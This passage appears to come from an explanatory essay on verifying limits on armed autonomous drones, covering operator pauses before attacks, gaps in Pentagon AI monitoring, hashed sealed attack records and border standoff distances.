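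A country might lose some drones by making them pause before attacking. In a border crisis, those losses may be acceptable if the pause avoids a mistaken attack on soldiers, because losing a machine puts less pressure on a government than losing a crew. In a major war, losing every drone that pauses could mean losing control of the air, and few commanders would accept the rule. Governments could limit the rule to peacetime and crises and require a political order to lift it. An opponent who learned of that order might reasonably take it as preparation for an attack.

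### Checking limits on software

Rivals would find it difficult to verify a pause, because it may exist only in software. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own. In 2023, the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. An inspector who watched an operator approve a target would not know whether a later software update had removed that step.

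Armed forces may not always monitor their own AI systems closely. NPR reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, a government that does not monitor its own software will struggle to prove to a rival how that software behaves.

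In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested keeping sealed records of attacks. A simple version would work like this:

1. The weapon's control system records what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when.
2. A computer turns the record into a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the record.
3. The state gives the hash to an international body but keeps the record secret.
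4. If another state complains about an attack, inspectors ask for the record and check that it still produces the same hash.

The times in the record could show whether an operator took 12 seconds or half a second to approve a target, but not whether the operator thought carefully or whether the record was accurate when the system created it. Inspectors would also learn about a violation only after the attack. Even so, a commander who expected an inspection would have a reason to keep the pause switched on.

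Limits on mobility are easier to check, because radar and satellites can see where many weapons are. Suppose two countries agree to keep armed drones at least 50 kilometres from a border. A drone that flies at 200 kilometres an hour would need 15 minutes to reach the border, which gives people time to notice it and call the other side without anyone having to inspect its software. The distance would help much less against a missile that travels at 680 metres a second, which would cross it in about 74 seconds. The rule would also be hard to apply in a narrow strait or to submarines that neither side can see.
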